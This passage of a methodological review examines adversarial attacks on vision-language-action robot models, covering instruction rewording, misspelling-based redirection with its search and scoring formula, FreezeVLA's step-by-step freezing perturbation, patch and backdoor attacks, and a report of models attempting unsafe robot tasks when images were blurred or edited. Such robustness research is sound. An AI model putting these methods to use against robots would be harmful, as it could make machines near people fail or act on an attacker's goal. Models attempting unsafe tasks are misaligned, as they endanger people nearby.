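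OpenVLA's published failure rates are only a rough substitute for the missing unperturbed runs. The published rate on Long is 46.3%, higher than the 41.5% with the misleading prefix. The stated limit of 200 steps per rollout adds to the doubt, because unattacked rollouts on Long took 355 steps on average in *SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a later study of six other VLA models. With a 200-step limit, almost every rollout on Long should have failed, whatever the instruction. The experimenters probably allowed more time there, but the failure rate without an attack is still unknown. The failure rate with blurred scope was 50.0%, close to the published 46.3%, so it is unclear whether that attack did any harm on Long.

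### Does natural wording explain the gap?

Yan and colleagues answer that plain GCG works more randomly, whereas their variants preserve the instruction's logical structure and coherence. This is a reasonable defence, because a weaker attack that passes as an ordinary command may be the greater threat. A person reading the robot's instructions would notice a string of gibberish, and a simple filter could reject it.

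For the defence to hold, someone has to measure how natural each altered instruction is, including those from GCG and random code, and then compare equally natural attacks. Yan and colleagues took a step towards this with Sentence-BERT, a network that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. They found that attacks succeeded more often as the altered text became less similar to the original. But they tested this only on Spatial, arguing that success rates on other suites are lower even without an attack. OpenVLA's published figures contradict this for Object, where the unattacked model does slightly better than on Spatial. A correlation across different attacks also doesn't show which one does the most harm at a given level of similarity.

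Similarity is not quite the right measure either, because a small change in wording can change the task. If "open the middle drawer" becomes "do not open the middle drawer", a robot that leaves the drawer shut has followed the instruction, but LIBERO counts a failure. In one of the paper's demonstrations, the attack removes the word "top" from a command about a drawer, so neither the robot nor a person could tell which drawer to open. In a more convincing demonstration, the attack rewords the description of the bowl's position on the stove, and the robot still moves to the stove but closes its gripper without grasping the bowl. To separate these cases, people would have to say what they would do if given the altered instruction. A failed rollout is evidence of a weakness in the model only if they would still carry out the original task.

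Harmless rewordings would be another control. Huang and colleagues note that "Pick up the red ball from the table" and "Grab the red ball off the table" mean the same but can lead a robot to behave differently. If randomly chosen synonyms cause as many failures as SGCG's replacements, the gradient does not make the attack more effective.

SGCG may have done worse than GCG partly because its search is poorer, and not only because its wording has to be natural. It picks one position and searches only there, which is also what made AutoPrompt so much weaker than GCG on chatbots. Running GCG's full search over SGCG's restricted vocabulary would be an easy way to measure how much of the gap comes from the search. The paper also doesn't report the string length, number of updates or set of training pictures for its GCG baseline, so the baseline may have been weaker than it could have been.

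### Redirecting the robot with a misspelling

Puthumanaillam and colleagues made the limits on wording part of the definition of success. Their attacker may change only the instruction, once, before the rollout begins. In the example of the bowl and the stove, the altered text has to pass four checks:

- Size: it differs from the original by at most 12 inserted, deleted or replaced characters.
- Readability: it contains at least two words, no invisible characters, no obvious junk words and not too much punctuation.
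- Leakage: it does not contain "plate", a synonym or close misspelling of it, or phrases such as "instead" and "ignore".
- Preservation: after spelling correction, it still has the same verb, object, relation and destination. It must also be closer to the original than to any other command in the robot's list, and a separate language model must agree that the task is unchanged.

The size limit would be far too loose on its own, since changing "stove" to "plate" takes only four replacements. The other checks exclude most of what makes the VLA-Fool results hard to interpret. The preservation check would reject a negated command, a missing "top" or a switch from "red" to "blue". However, a program and a language model make these decisions. The team compared the language model's judgements with human labels while tuning it, but no person reviews the instructions during the search.

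The search runs for up to eight rounds. In each, it generates up to 512 altered instructions by inserting, deleting, swapping or repeating characters, adding punctuation or spaces, or appending a harmless word such as "carefully". GCG's gradients can contribute suggestions too, but the method works without them. Those that pass the checks receive a score on stored pictures. For each picture, let b be the squared distance between the candidate's action and the model's action under the original command, and t the squared distance to its action under the attacker's command, both divided by the squared distance between those two actions. The score, which should be low, is

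average of max(0, t − b + 0.05) + 0.5 · average of t + 0.02 · number of changed characters

Suppose the original command would move the arm by 0 and the attacker's by 1. A candidate that moves it by 0.7 has t = 0.09 and b = 0.49, so the first term is 0 and the second is 0.045. A candidate that moves it by 0.3 has t = 0.49 and b = 0.09, so the first term is 0.45 and the second is 0.245. The first term therefore favours instructions that push the robot towards the attacker's task, not just away from the user's.

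The search then runs the robot with up to 16 of the best candidates and adds pictures from some of these rollouts to the stored set, for the reasons given earlier about DAgger and the tracking bound. Once an instruction works, the search undoes the changes to it one by one for as long as the attack still succeeds.

### What the search is compared with

Puthumanaillam and colleagues did not run GCG as a separate baseline. They compared the full method with simpler searches, all on the flow-matching model π0.5 and the Goal suite:

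| Search | Redirected, % |
|---|---|
| Random changes that pass the checks | 11.7 |
| Scoring on a fixed set of pictures | 54.8 |
| Full method without comparison to the original command | 71.6 |
| Full method without pictures from attacked rollouts | 79.3 |
| Full method | 95.1 |

The random changes obey the same limits on wording as the search, so they provide the control that VLA-Fool's variants lacked. They show that ordinary typing errors seldom send the robot to a particular wrong place, and that most of the 95.1% is due to the search. The search on fixed pictures is the closest to an adapted version of Jones and colleagues' attack, since both match actions on stored pictures. The full method's 40-point lead over it is good evidence that an action-matching loss alone is not enough. The cause of that lead is less certain, because the paper describes the 54.8% and 79.3% versions as both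 using the two commands for comparison and both leaving out pictures from attacked rollouts, and does not explain how they differ. A separate results table also gives 97.9% instead of 95.1% for what appears to be the same model, suite and method.

The reported query count cannot be right as defined. The full method reportedly needs 41.6 queries per success, where a query is one prediction from one picture and the total includes the two test runs before the search. But the attack program has π0.5 execute five actions per prediction, and Wu, Shi and colleagues' unattacked rollouts with this model on Goal last about 105 steps, so the two test runs alone would take about 42 queries. The figure is more likely a count of whole rollouts or tested instructions.

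### Nine models

The team ran the full method on nine models fine-tuned for LIBERO. Averaged over the four suites, the results were:

| Model | Form of its actions | Redirected, % | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Flow matching | 97.5 | 2.6 |
| GR00T-N1 | Flow matching | 96.8 | 2.5 |
| π0-fast | Compressed tokens | 95.6 | 2.4 |
| SmolVLA | Continuous blocks | 94.7 | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Continuous blocks | 93.9 | 3.8 |
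| MolmoAct | Tokens | 93.4 | 3.1 |
| OpenVLA | Tokens | 91.8 | 3.7 |
| Octo | Diffusion | 88.6 | 4.2 |
| VLA-0 | Numbers written as text | 82.8 | 5.4 |

The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven of the nine models. It needed no new loss for any model because it compares movements only after the model has decoded them. VLA-0 was the most resistant, perhaps because it combines eight predictions for every action. On OpenVLA, most failures were the ones the attacker intended, since 94.6% of attacked rollouts failed the user's task and 93.2% ended in the attacker's chosen state.

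These percentages cover only "attackable" cases, where a preliminary test showed that the model can carry out both tasks when told to. This filter also removes cases where a model ignores its instruction, but it removes many cases from the weaker models. On Long, OpenVLA could carry out the attacker's task in only 48.1% of cases, so its 86.0% success rate there corresponds to at most 41% of all cases. The results tables don't include the number of remaining cases, so readers can't compute confidence intervals.

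The attacker can also use up to 128 rollouts from one starting position to search for a successful instruction. The final test uses the same position, with a fixed random seed for models with random outputs, so a typing error that works by luck in that one situation counts as a success. The random-changes baseline guards against this if it had the same number of attempts, which the paper does not specify. The simulations do not test whether a successful instruction still works when the bowl starts a few centimetres away.

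Such small edits may work partly because of how the model splits up words. π0.5 processes "staove" as the pieces "st", "a", "o" and "ve". Puthumanaillam and colleagues kept the picture fixed and replaced the network's internal values for individual pieces with those from the original command. Restoring the values for the destination removed the pull towards the plate, whereas restoring those for "put" or "bowl" made little difference. This links the effect to the destination word but does not explain why misspelling "stove" should lead to the plate. Perhaps the model falls back on a familiar task when it cannot recognise the destination. If that were the full explanation, however, random misspellings should have had a success rate well above 11.7% whenever the plate was the fallback.

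Correcting the text before it reaches the model makes the attack less successful. With π0.5 on Goal, and with the search rerun against each defence, removing extra spaces lowered the attack's success rate from 95.1% to 83.7%, removing punctuation lowered it to 58.3%, and correcting spelling lowered it to 31.8%. Replacing the instruction with the most similar command from a fixed list lowered it to 7.4%. This last rate should be close to zero, because the preservation check already rejects any text whose most similar command is not the original, so the defence should turn every permitted attack back into the original command. The check and the defence probably prepare the text differently, for instance by correcting spelling only in the check.

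### What counts as success

On OpenVLA, GCG's gibberish made 79.2% of rollouts fail, and a few changed characters redirected 91.8%. It would be wrong to conclude that misspellings are the stronger attack, because the two studies classify the same events differently. In the bowl example, the classifications are:

| What happens | Yan and colleagues | Puthumanaillam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The robot drops the bowl on the table | Success | Failure |
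| The bowl ends up on the plate, and the text still reads as the original command | Success | Success |
| The bowl ends up on the plate because the text names the plate | Success | Failure |
| The robot would have failed even without the attack | Success | Excluded |

The redirection study defines attack success more strictly than VLA-Fool, but it searches for attacks in the same situation it tests and excludes cases where the attack could not succeed. VLA-Fool's rates include an unknown share of failures that would have happened without an attack. For OpenVLA, the closest comparable figures are the redirection study's 94.6%, the share of attackable rollouts in which the user's task failed, and VLA-Fool's relative attack success rate for GCG, which is about 73% if the published unperturbed rates apply. These figures are still based on different numbers of attempts per scene.

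Wu, Shi and colleagues trained a small language model to edit instructions, rewarding it when π0.5 failed a task that π0.5 had completed with the original text. They then tested the editor on tasks it had not practised on, where it had to write its edit without first trying it on the robot. Across six models and 360 rollouts, task success fell by 20.6 points, from 93.9% to 73.3%. On π0.5 it fell by 16.7 points, whereas Puthumanaillam and colleagues made the same model fail in 98.4% of attackable cases by changing two or three characters. Stricter limits on wording cannot explain the trained editor's weaker results, because it could change up to 200 characters and nothing checked that the task's meaning survived. The difference is probably that Puthumanaillam and colleagues could search with dozens of rollouts in the same scene.

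Most of the drop in success occurred on Goal, the suite in which only the instruction distinguishes the tasks. Success fell by 48.9 points there, compared with 8.9 points on both Spatial and Object. The baseline was GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose language model with the same editing tools but no training for the attack. It lowered success by 14.5 points, compared with 16.7 for the trained editor. If both figures come from the 60 rollouts that the set-up implies for one model, the trained editor caused only about one more failure than GPT-5 mini.

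## Random noise and ordinary disturbances as controls

Image attacks and changes to the physical scene need a control, just as the trained instruction editor had GPT-5 mini as a baseline. The control should measure how often the robot fails under an unoptimised disturbance of the same size.

### Noise without a zero point

Yan and colleagues added six kinds of random noise to OpenVLA's camera images. Gaussian noise shifts each pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels completely black or white. The failure rates, in per cent, were:

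| Noise and setting | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 30 | 21.4 | 86.7 | 19.1 | 66.7 | 48.5 |
| Salt-and-pepper, 0.02 | 76.2 | 96.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 84.9 |
| Speckle, 0.3 | 33.3 | 87.0 | 45.2 | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| Uniform, 250 | 28.6 | 90.0 | 21.4 | 66.7 | 51.7 |
| Pseudo-random pattern, 30 | 23.8 | 97.0 | 23.8 | 70.8 | 53.8 |
| Privacy-style randomisation, 0.02 | 14.3 | 66.7 | 85.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 |

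As with the text attacks, the results table doesn't include failure rates without perturbation. If OpenVLA's published rates apply, Gaussian noise has a relative attack success rate of 33%, and about three quarters of the increase in failures comes from Object. On Goal, the robot failed slightly less often with Gaussian noise than in the published results without it. On Long, it failed 33.3% of the time with the privacy-style noise, compared with the published rate of 46.3%. Noise is unlikely to have helped the robot. The difference could be due to small samples, which seem to be the same size as in the text experiments, or this copy of the model may have had different ordinary failure rates.

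The noise strengths have no common unit either. One is set as a standard deviation, another apparently as a share of pixels, and a third as a privacy parameter. Yan and colleagues describe these settings as mid-level and also vary the strength of each noise, but that does not make the different kinds of noise comparable.

The two kinds of noise can be roughly compared by their root-mean-square change, the square root of the average squared change per pixel. For the Gaussian noise, this is about 30 on the scale of 0 to 255. If salt-and-pepper noise changes 2% of the pixels, and each moves by 127.5 from mid-grey, its root-mean-square change is √0.02 × 127.5, or about 18. The salt-and-pepper noise, which was more harmful, was therefore weaker than the Gaussian noise by this measure, though stronger by the largest change to a single pixel.

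Yan and colleagues conclude that abrupt, localised changes disrupt the model more than smoothly distributed noise. Their second example is speckle noise, but its failure rate is 83.3% in the text and 53.8% in the table. The cameras record at 768 by 768 pixels, and the program then shrinks the picture to 224 by 224. If the noise is added before this step, averaging about 12 pixels into one would weaken independent noise by a factor of 3.4, but they do not specify when it is added.

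*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested similar noise at higher strengths. OpenVLA failed in 99.2% of rollouts under Gaussian noise with σ = 70. With 10% of pixels forced to black or white, it failed in 78.4%, less often than in VLA-Fool with a setting of 0.02. The flow-matching model π0 instead failed more often with the corrupted pixels (79.2%) than under Gaussian noise (48.6%). A ranking of noise types therefore applies only to the model, strength and set-up tested.

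### Noise in the actions

Guo and colleagues tested 17 disturbances. In one experiment, they put noise on a common scale by expressing it as a percentage of the largest value allowed. Adding noise of 0.05 to the actions, or 2.5% of the range from −1 to 1, cut π0's success rate from 96.0% to 52.4%. At 0.1, the robot failed completely. Across the 17 disturbances at their standard settings, π0 succeeded in 44.5% of rollouts with disturbed actions, 62.6% with disturbed images, 74.8% with a disturbed environment and 80.9% with altered instructions.

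The conclusion that actions are the most fragile part of the system depends partly on how the noise is scaled. An action error of 5% of the range can be as large as the small movement the robot was supposed to make, while a 5% change in a pixel is about 13 brightness levels, which looks like faint grain.

The effect of an error also depends on how long it keeps the same direction. π0's success rate was 23.0% with a constant offset of 0.03 in every action, but 63.5% with new random errors of up to 0.04 at each step. If nothing corrects them, 100 offsets of 0.03 add up to 3. The random errors have a standard deviation of 0.04/√3, or 0.023, so 100 of them typically add up to 0.23. Noise that changes at every step is therefore a mild control for an attack that keeps pushing the arm the same way.

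One of the 17 tests is directly relevant to patches. It placed three irrelevant objects near the target or the goal, and π0 succeeded 93.1% of the time and OpenVLA 72.3%, close to their ordinary rates. Unfamiliar objects in view therefore do not by themselves explain why optimised patches make nearly every rollout fail.

### The same disturbance, random and optimised

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, came closest to a matched control. They varied three things in the LIBERO simulator:

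- the orientation of an object, turned by up to 90 degrees either way on the table
- the position of a light of fixed size and brightness
- the position of an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, in the middle of the tabletop

In the random condition they drew these values uniformly from the allowed range. In the optimised condition a search method called CMA-ES drew ten settings at a time, measured how far each one changed the model's actions, and moved its next draws towards the most disruptive ones. It ran for 50 rounds and needed no gradients. The average failure rates over 500 rollouts per suite, in per cent, were:

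| Model and disturbance | Clean | Random | Optimised | Share of the increase already present at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, object turned | 23.5 | 55.7 | 82.6 | 54 |
| OpenVLA, light moved | 23.5 | 38.1 | 62.6 | 37 |
| OpenVLA, picture moved | 23.5 | 33.2 | 71.2 | 20 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, object turned | 4.7 | 42.0 | 67.6 | 59 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, light moved | 4.7 | 25.6 | 48.2 | 48 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, picture moved | 4.7 | 21.2 | 56.6 | 32 |

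OpenVLA's clean rates are again identical to the published ones, but the comparison between random and optimised settings does not depend on them.

More than half of the harm from turning objects required no search. Some of that harm may not be the model's fault, because a box turned sideways can be harder to grasp. Choosing the position of the picture on the table raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 33.2% to 71.2%, even though the picture's content was never optimised. A noise patch is therefore a poor control for an attack patch placed somewhere more sensitive.

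The optimised condition also selected its position after about 500 tries, while the random condition used positions without selecting for disruption. Comparing the optimised position with the most disruptive of 500 random ones would show how much CMA-ES improves on random search. That comparison matters little to someone who only wants to know how bad the worst position is.

### Ordinary changes that stop the robot

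A failure rate near 100% does not require an attack. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, generated 14,000 variants of LIBERO's 40 tasks, each with one kind of change, and ran ten models on them. Three of the models failed this often, in per cent:

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Camera position | 98.9 | 40.3 | 84.2 |
| Arm's starting pose | 95.9 | 62.8 | 93.4 |
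| Wording of the instruction | 73.2 | 18.5 | 39.0 |
| Lighting | 95.6 | 14.2 | 20.4 |
| Background | 74.7 | 7.6 | 21.5 |
| Image noise | 80.7 | 23.3 | 20.6 |
| Object layout | 68.4 | 22.9 | 29.6 |

Moving the camera made OpenVLA fail about as often as the strongest adversarial patches do. Some of the changes put the camera at twice its usual distance or moved it up to 75 degrees around the scene, though Fei and colleagues call them modest.

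The effect of a lighting disturbance depends heavily on its range. OpenVLA failed in 95.6% of rollouts under the ordinary lighting changes here, in 35.6% under those of Guo and colleagues, and in 62.6% under the optimised lighting of Liu and colleagues. Because ordinary lighting in one study caused more failures than worst-case lighting in another, a control taken from a different study could make the same attack look either powerful or useless.

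Two changes together can also lower the success rate more than their separate effects suggest. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 85.8% of rollouts with a new background and 57.3% with a moved camera. If these effects were independent, it would succeed in about 49% of rollouts with both changes, but it succeeded in 37.7% of the 2,000 tested. Anyone testing a patch under changed lighting therefore needs a control under the same lighting.

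The effect of a disturbance also depends on which camera sees it. Three models that have a wrist camera as well as a fixed one still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts when the fixed camera's image was completely blacked out. A patch visible only to the fixed camera therefore leaves such models a good deal of usable information.

For the public benchmark, Fei and colleagues removed variants that all or most of the models had solved, leaving 10,030. Its scores are therefore useful for ranking models but do not estimate how often everyday changes cause failures. Newer models also do far better on it, so a control rate measured on one model cannot be used for another. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success overall and 96.2% with a changed starting pose, compared with OpenVLA's 3.5% for a changed starting pose.

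### When the model barely uses the instruction

OpenVLA-OFT performed well with reworded instructions, and Fei and colleagues suspected that it was not using them. When they replaced the instruction with a blank, success on the Object suite hardly changed, and they report a marked drop only on the Long suite. When they instead named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. The robot was told to pick up the butter but picked up the alphabet soup, as it had learned to do in that scene.

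*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) similarly concludes that reported success rates above 90% largely reflect memorised mappings, not an understanding of instructions. Its test changes the objects, their positions, the wording of the instructions or the task itself. According to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), the official protocol runs each of a suite's ten tasks 20 times for every kind of change. With these 200 trials, a measured success rate of 50% has a 95% interval of 43% to 57%.

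The lack of a marked drop on Goal is puzzling. Only the instruction distinguishes the ten tasks there, so without it the robot should choose the right task about one time in ten. The results for rewording fit this expectation better. On the public benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 46.8% of tasks with reworded instructions on Goal and 1.0% on Object.

Suppose the meaning of the instruction affects what the robot does in a share q of tasks, and the robot ordinarily fails at a rate f in all of them. An attack that only changes the meaning can then cause a failure rate of at most

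q + (1 − q) · f

With q = 0.2 and f = 0.05, the limit is 24%. In the remaining 80% of tasks (1 − q), the robot would ignore a legitimate change of command as readily as a malicious one, so the low limit is not evidence of robustness. An attack can exceed the limit only by disturbing the network in some other way, for instance with unfamiliar tokens that upset the computation of movements. Its success rate then measures sensitivity to strange input, not whether the attacker has misled the robot about its task.

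The original OpenVLA does react to its text, but perhaps mostly to unfamiliar wording. Fei and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the commands with irrelevant context or indirect descriptions, so that a plate might become a flat surface used for holding food. The failure rates on their public benchmark, in per cent, are close to those that Yan and colleagues found with GCG's optimised gibberish:

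| Text given to OpenVLA | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded, Fei and colleagues | 72.3 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 77.0 |
| GCG, Yan and colleagues | 73.8 | 80.0 | 88.1 | 75.0 | 79.2 |

These are separate experiments, the benchmark leaves out easy variants, and some of the rewordings would confuse a person. Guo and colleagues tried milder rewordings, and OpenVLA failed in 42.3% of rollouts when they substituted synonyms and in 40.9% when they restructured the sentence. The failure rate under GCG is therefore about 2 to 38 percentage points higher than under rewording, depending on which rewording is the control.

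Text attacks would be much easier to interpret alongside two short tests, one with a blank instruction and one with a different command. If a blank instruction leaves the success rate unchanged, an attack that does no harm is not evidence of robustness. If the robot also carries out the different command, its resistance to an altered command is stronger evidence. Puthumanaillam and colleagues included this second test when they selected cases for their redirection attack. If their copy of OpenVLA-OFT behaved like the one Fei and colleagues tested, few cases on Object can have passed, and the high success rate there would cover only those few.

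### Blurred images and unsafe tasks

In November 2026, the company Robocurve instead measured whether models attempt unsafe tasks that they should refuse. According to ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026), five general-purpose vision-language models controlled two robot arms in five such tasks. The researchers gave the unsafe instruction every time and varied the camera images. The models attempted the task in 81 of 300 trials with clear images (27%), 263 of 300 with blurred images (88%), and 291 of 300 with images edited to make the scene look harmless (97%).

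Blurring alone produced 182 of the 210 additional attempts when the rate rose from 27% to 97%. Without the blurred condition, the deceptive edits would have seemed to cause the whole increase. However, blurring can hide the hazard a model must recognise in order to refuse, so it is not a neutral control. Blurring a part of the picture that contains no hazard would show whether poor image quality alone increases attempts. Each pairing of model and task also had only 12 of the 300 trials if Robocurve divided them evenly, and repeated trials of the same pairing probably had similar outcomes.

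The 27% depends heavily on the tasks and models. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes an earlier Robocurve test in which two general-purpose models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, were given four unsafe tasks with no disguise and attempted them in 158 of 160 trials. Edited images could have added at most two attempts, so an experimenter might have concluded that the edits had no effect.

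### Building a matched control

A control patch should have the same size and position as the attack patch, be visible to the same cameras for the same length of time, and appear in rollouts with the same starting positions. Its content also matters, since OpenVLA's average failure rate was 28.3% with Wang and colleagues' noise patch and 39.5% with DURA's unoptimised picture. Random pixels may be less conspicuous than an optimised pattern, because fine noise blurs into grey when the program shrinks the camera image. Cutting the optimised patch into small tiles and shuffling them would keep its colours and much of its contrast but destroy the larger pattern. Several shuffles are better than one, in case one arrangement happens to be harmful.

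When an attack faintly perturbs the whole image, the control has to match the typical size of its pixel changes as well as the stated limit. With a limit of 8 levels, PGD often changes most pixels by close to 8, whereas uniform noise between −8 and 8 has a root-mean-square change of only 8/√3, or about 4.6. Randomly adding or subtracting exactly 8 at each pixel avoids this shortfall. Turning the optimised perturbation upside down preserves both its size and its texture. If the attack uses one fixed pattern throughout a rollout, the control should too, because noise that changes with every image may partly cancel out.

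Random text edits should change as many characters as the attack and pass the same checks on wording. Puthumanaillam and colleagues' random baseline meets both conditions, but VLA-Fool's random-code suffix does not.

Like any baseline, the control needs as many attempts as the attack. The experimenter should then select the most disruptive attempt from each and test both from starting positions that were not used to select them.

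## Benchmarks that run many attacks under one protocol

Most attack studies use their own models, controls and number of rollouts, so two published success rates can differ for reasons unrelated to the attacks. A shared benchmark should remove this problem by running every attack on the same models and tasks. Li and colleagues released AttackVLA in November 2025 and describe it as the first unified framework for evaluating attacks on VLA models. They report results for six attacks on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast over the four LIBERO suites, using the settings originally published for each attack.

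Three of the six are the patch attacks UADA, UPA and TMA. PGD and FreezeVLA add a faint perturbation to the whole picture. RoboGCG, which Jones and colleagues adapted from GCG, changes the instruction. The average scores over the four suites, in per cent, were:

| Attack | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | The robot fails its task | 100 | 39.5 | not run |
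| UPA | The robot fails its task | 94.2 | 43.6 | not run |
| TMA | The robot fails its task | 100 | 54.7 | 24.8 |
| PGD | The arm stays still | 17.0 | 20.1 | 2.5 |
| RoboGCG | The arm stays still | 79.1 | 6.9 | 0 |
| FreezeVLA | The arm stays still | 95.4 | 73.3 | 59.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that PGD is a weak baseline for robots and that FreezeVLA is the best attack for paralysing them. Of the three models, they found OpenVLA the most vulnerable and π0-fast the most robust, and they attribute the differences to the action tokeniser. They also tested backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model misbehaves when a trigger appears. These attacks require much more access than placing a sticker or editing a picture, so their scores, often close to 100%, should be compared separately.

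Earlier re-runs of UPA on OpenVLA disagreed widely, with average failure rates of 97.4% and 48.9%. The lower figure now looks like the exception. The AttackVLA benchmark found a rate of 94.2%, and the robot's success rates in *RECLAIM* (2026), a study of a defence against patches, imply that UPA made the undefended model fail in 91.3% of rollouts.

AttackVLA leaves out UMA, the adapted classifier attack, although UMA did about as well as UADA in the original simulations. The AttackVLA results table also has no row for random noise or for unperturbed rollouts.

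### How FreezeVLA stops the arm

*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has the model's weights and can edit the camera picture but doesn't know what the user will ask for, so the perturbation has to work with instructions the attacker has never seen. The team (not the Wang and colleagues who designed UADA) argues that a robot that stops during surgery or on a production line can be as dangerous as one that moves wrongly, and that people may mistake the stopped robot for one on standby.

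The attack raises the probability of a single token that stops movement. SpatialVLA and π0-fast mark the end of a block of actions with an end-of-sequence token, so a model that outputs this token immediately gives the robot nothing to do. For OpenVLA, the target is a token that means "do nothing". The attack works as follows:

1. Collect 20 reference instructions, either at random from other datasets or from the language model o3.
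2. In each instruction, find the word with the largest gradient and replace it with a synonym. Keep the replacement if it does not make the stopping token more probable. Repeat this ten times.
3. Add up the gradients over all 20 instructions, and change each pixel by 1/255 in the direction that makes the stopping token more probable. No pixel may end up more than 4/255 from its original value.
4. Go back to step 2, until the picture has had 100 updates.

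Steps 2 and 3 work against each other. If x is the original picture, x′ the altered one and p an instruction, the attack seeks

min over x′ of [ max over synonyms of Σₚ −ln P(stop | x′, p) ], with |x′ − x| ≤ 4/255 at every pixel

(The paper's update formula adds the gradient of the quantity its objective minimises, so either the formula or the objective has the wrong sign.) The instructions soon stop making sense. In one example, "put the bowl on the scale" becomes "put the bowl on the weighing machine" and later "put the bowl on the see cable car". This doesn't matter, because the attack only needs varied inputs that resist freezing.

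The team also ran simpler versions of the attack, which AttackVLA's table leaves out. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Method | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.3 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD with one instruction | 17.0 | 20.1 | 2.5 |
| 20 random instructions, no synonym search | 92.0 | 49.0 | 25.4 |
| 20 instructions from o3, no synonym search | 93.4 | 70.1 | 49.1 |
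| FreezeVLA, random instructions | 93.2 | 65.1 | 54.2 |
| FreezeVLA, instructions from o3 | 95.4 | 73.3 | 59.8 |

On OpenVLA, FreezeVLA leads PGD by 78.4 points, but 75 of those come from optimising over 20 instructions instead of one. With instructions from o3, the synonym search adds only 2.0 points on OpenVLA and 3.2 on SpatialVLA, though it adds 10.7 on π0-fast. With a single random instruction, FreezeVLA scored 20.0% on SpatialVLA, practically the same as PGD. PGD was therefore weak mainly because it was optimised for one instruction and tested with another. A slightly more careful baseline, optimised over several instructions, would have come close to FreezeVLA on OpenVLA and SpatialVLA.

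### Scores carried over from another paper

All 24 suite-level scores for PGD and FreezeVLA in AttackVLA exactly match those in the FreezeVLA paper, so AttackVLA seems to have copied them rather than run the attacks again. The FreezeVLA paper calls its third model π0, but it was presumably π0-fast, because the flow-matching π0 has no end-of-sequence token to target.

The two papers also define the score differently. Wang, Li and colleagues count the share of altered pictures that freeze the model, while AttackVLA's static rate is a share of whole rollouts. Of the 24 scores, 21 match multiples of 1/256 after rounding, which suggests a test with 256 pictures per suite. The scores for UADA, UPA and TMA are all multiples of 0.2%, which fits 500 rollouts per suite.

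Testing this attack on one picture may be a reasonable substitute for a rollout. If the arm doesn't move, the next picture is the same, so a deterministic model should freeze again. This reasoning doesn't apply to attacks that make the arm move, because the view shifts and the perturbation may stop working. Even for the freezing attack, this argument assumes that the attacker keeps adding the same perturbation to the camera feed, and only complete rollouts would show how often the arm stays frozen.

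### Failing the task and standing still

An arm that never moves cannot complete a task, so the failure rate is at least as high as the static rate. PGD's static rate on OpenVLA was only 17.0%, but the robot may still have failed most or all of its tasks. When Zhang and colleagues used PGD to disturb the model's image features instead, with the same nominal limit of 4/255, the robot failed in every rollout.

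RoboGCG's 0% on π0-fast has the same problem. The arm moved at some point in every trial, but it might have done the task normally or thrown the bowl across the table. Jones and colleagues designed the attack to produce chosen movements, so standing still is only one of the outcomes it could be used to cause.

UADA, UPA and TMA therefore can't be ranked against PGD, RoboGCG and FreezeVLA. The lower limit does imply that if FreezeVLA's 73.3% on SpatialVLA held for complete rollouts, FreezeVLA would cause more task failures than TMA, which reached 54.7%. Their threat models would still differ, because FreezeVLA needs control of the camera feed and TMA needs only a patch in view.

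Scoring every attack both ways would have taken little extra work, since a recording of a rollout shows whether the robot completed the task and whether the arm moved. This would have been especially informative for TMA, whose usual target, a movement of 0, is also meant to stop the arm.

### How often the models fail anyway

*Mind-VLA* (2026), a paper on a competing model, reports that SpatialVLA fails in 21.9% of rollouts without an attack. Against that baseline, UADA's 39.5% failure rate is a relative attack success rate of 22%, and TMA's 54.7% is a relative rate of 42%. UADA appears strongest on LIBERO-10, with 82.8% failures, but SpatialVLA already fails in 44.5% of rollouts there without an attack.

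The true effects may be smaller still, because the copies of SpatialVLA used in AttackVLA may have been worse than the published model. The results for the backdoored copies give an indication. Li and colleagues measured how often these copies failed when no trigger was present, and their averages are next to the patch results here, in per cent:

| Model | Published failures, no attack | Backdoored copies, no trigger | UADA | UPA | TMA |
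|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5 | 7.6–12.4 | 100 | 94.2 | 100 |
| SpatialVLA | 21.9 | 39.0–42.9 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 54.7 |
| π0-fast | 11.9 | 22.3–24.5 | – | – | 24.8 |

The published rate for π0-fast comes from *VeriSpace* (2026), a study of a method for checking robot actions. If the models attacked with patches were about as good as the backdoored copies, then UADA did not measurably harm SpatialVLA, and TMA did not measurably harm π0-fast on average. TMA would have had a clear effect on π0-fast only on Spatial, where the robot failed in 26.0% of rollouts under attack, compared with 10% to 16% for the backdoored copies.

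Planting the backdoor may have weakened these copies, in which case the comparison would understate the attacks' effect. But the backdoored copies of OpenVLA failed less often than the published model, so a backdoor does not always make a model worse. Running each attacked model without a patch would have resolved this. Without those runs, the table shows little more than that the patch attacks greatly harm OpenVLA and that TMA probably does some harm to SpatialVLA.

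### Does the action tokeniser explain the differences?

Li and colleagues suggest that models with simple binned actions, such as OpenVLA, are easier to attack. But they also classify SpatialVLA as a model with binned actions, and TMA's score is 45 points lower on SpatialVLA than on OpenVLA. That gap is larger than the 30-point drop from SpatialVLA to π0-fast.

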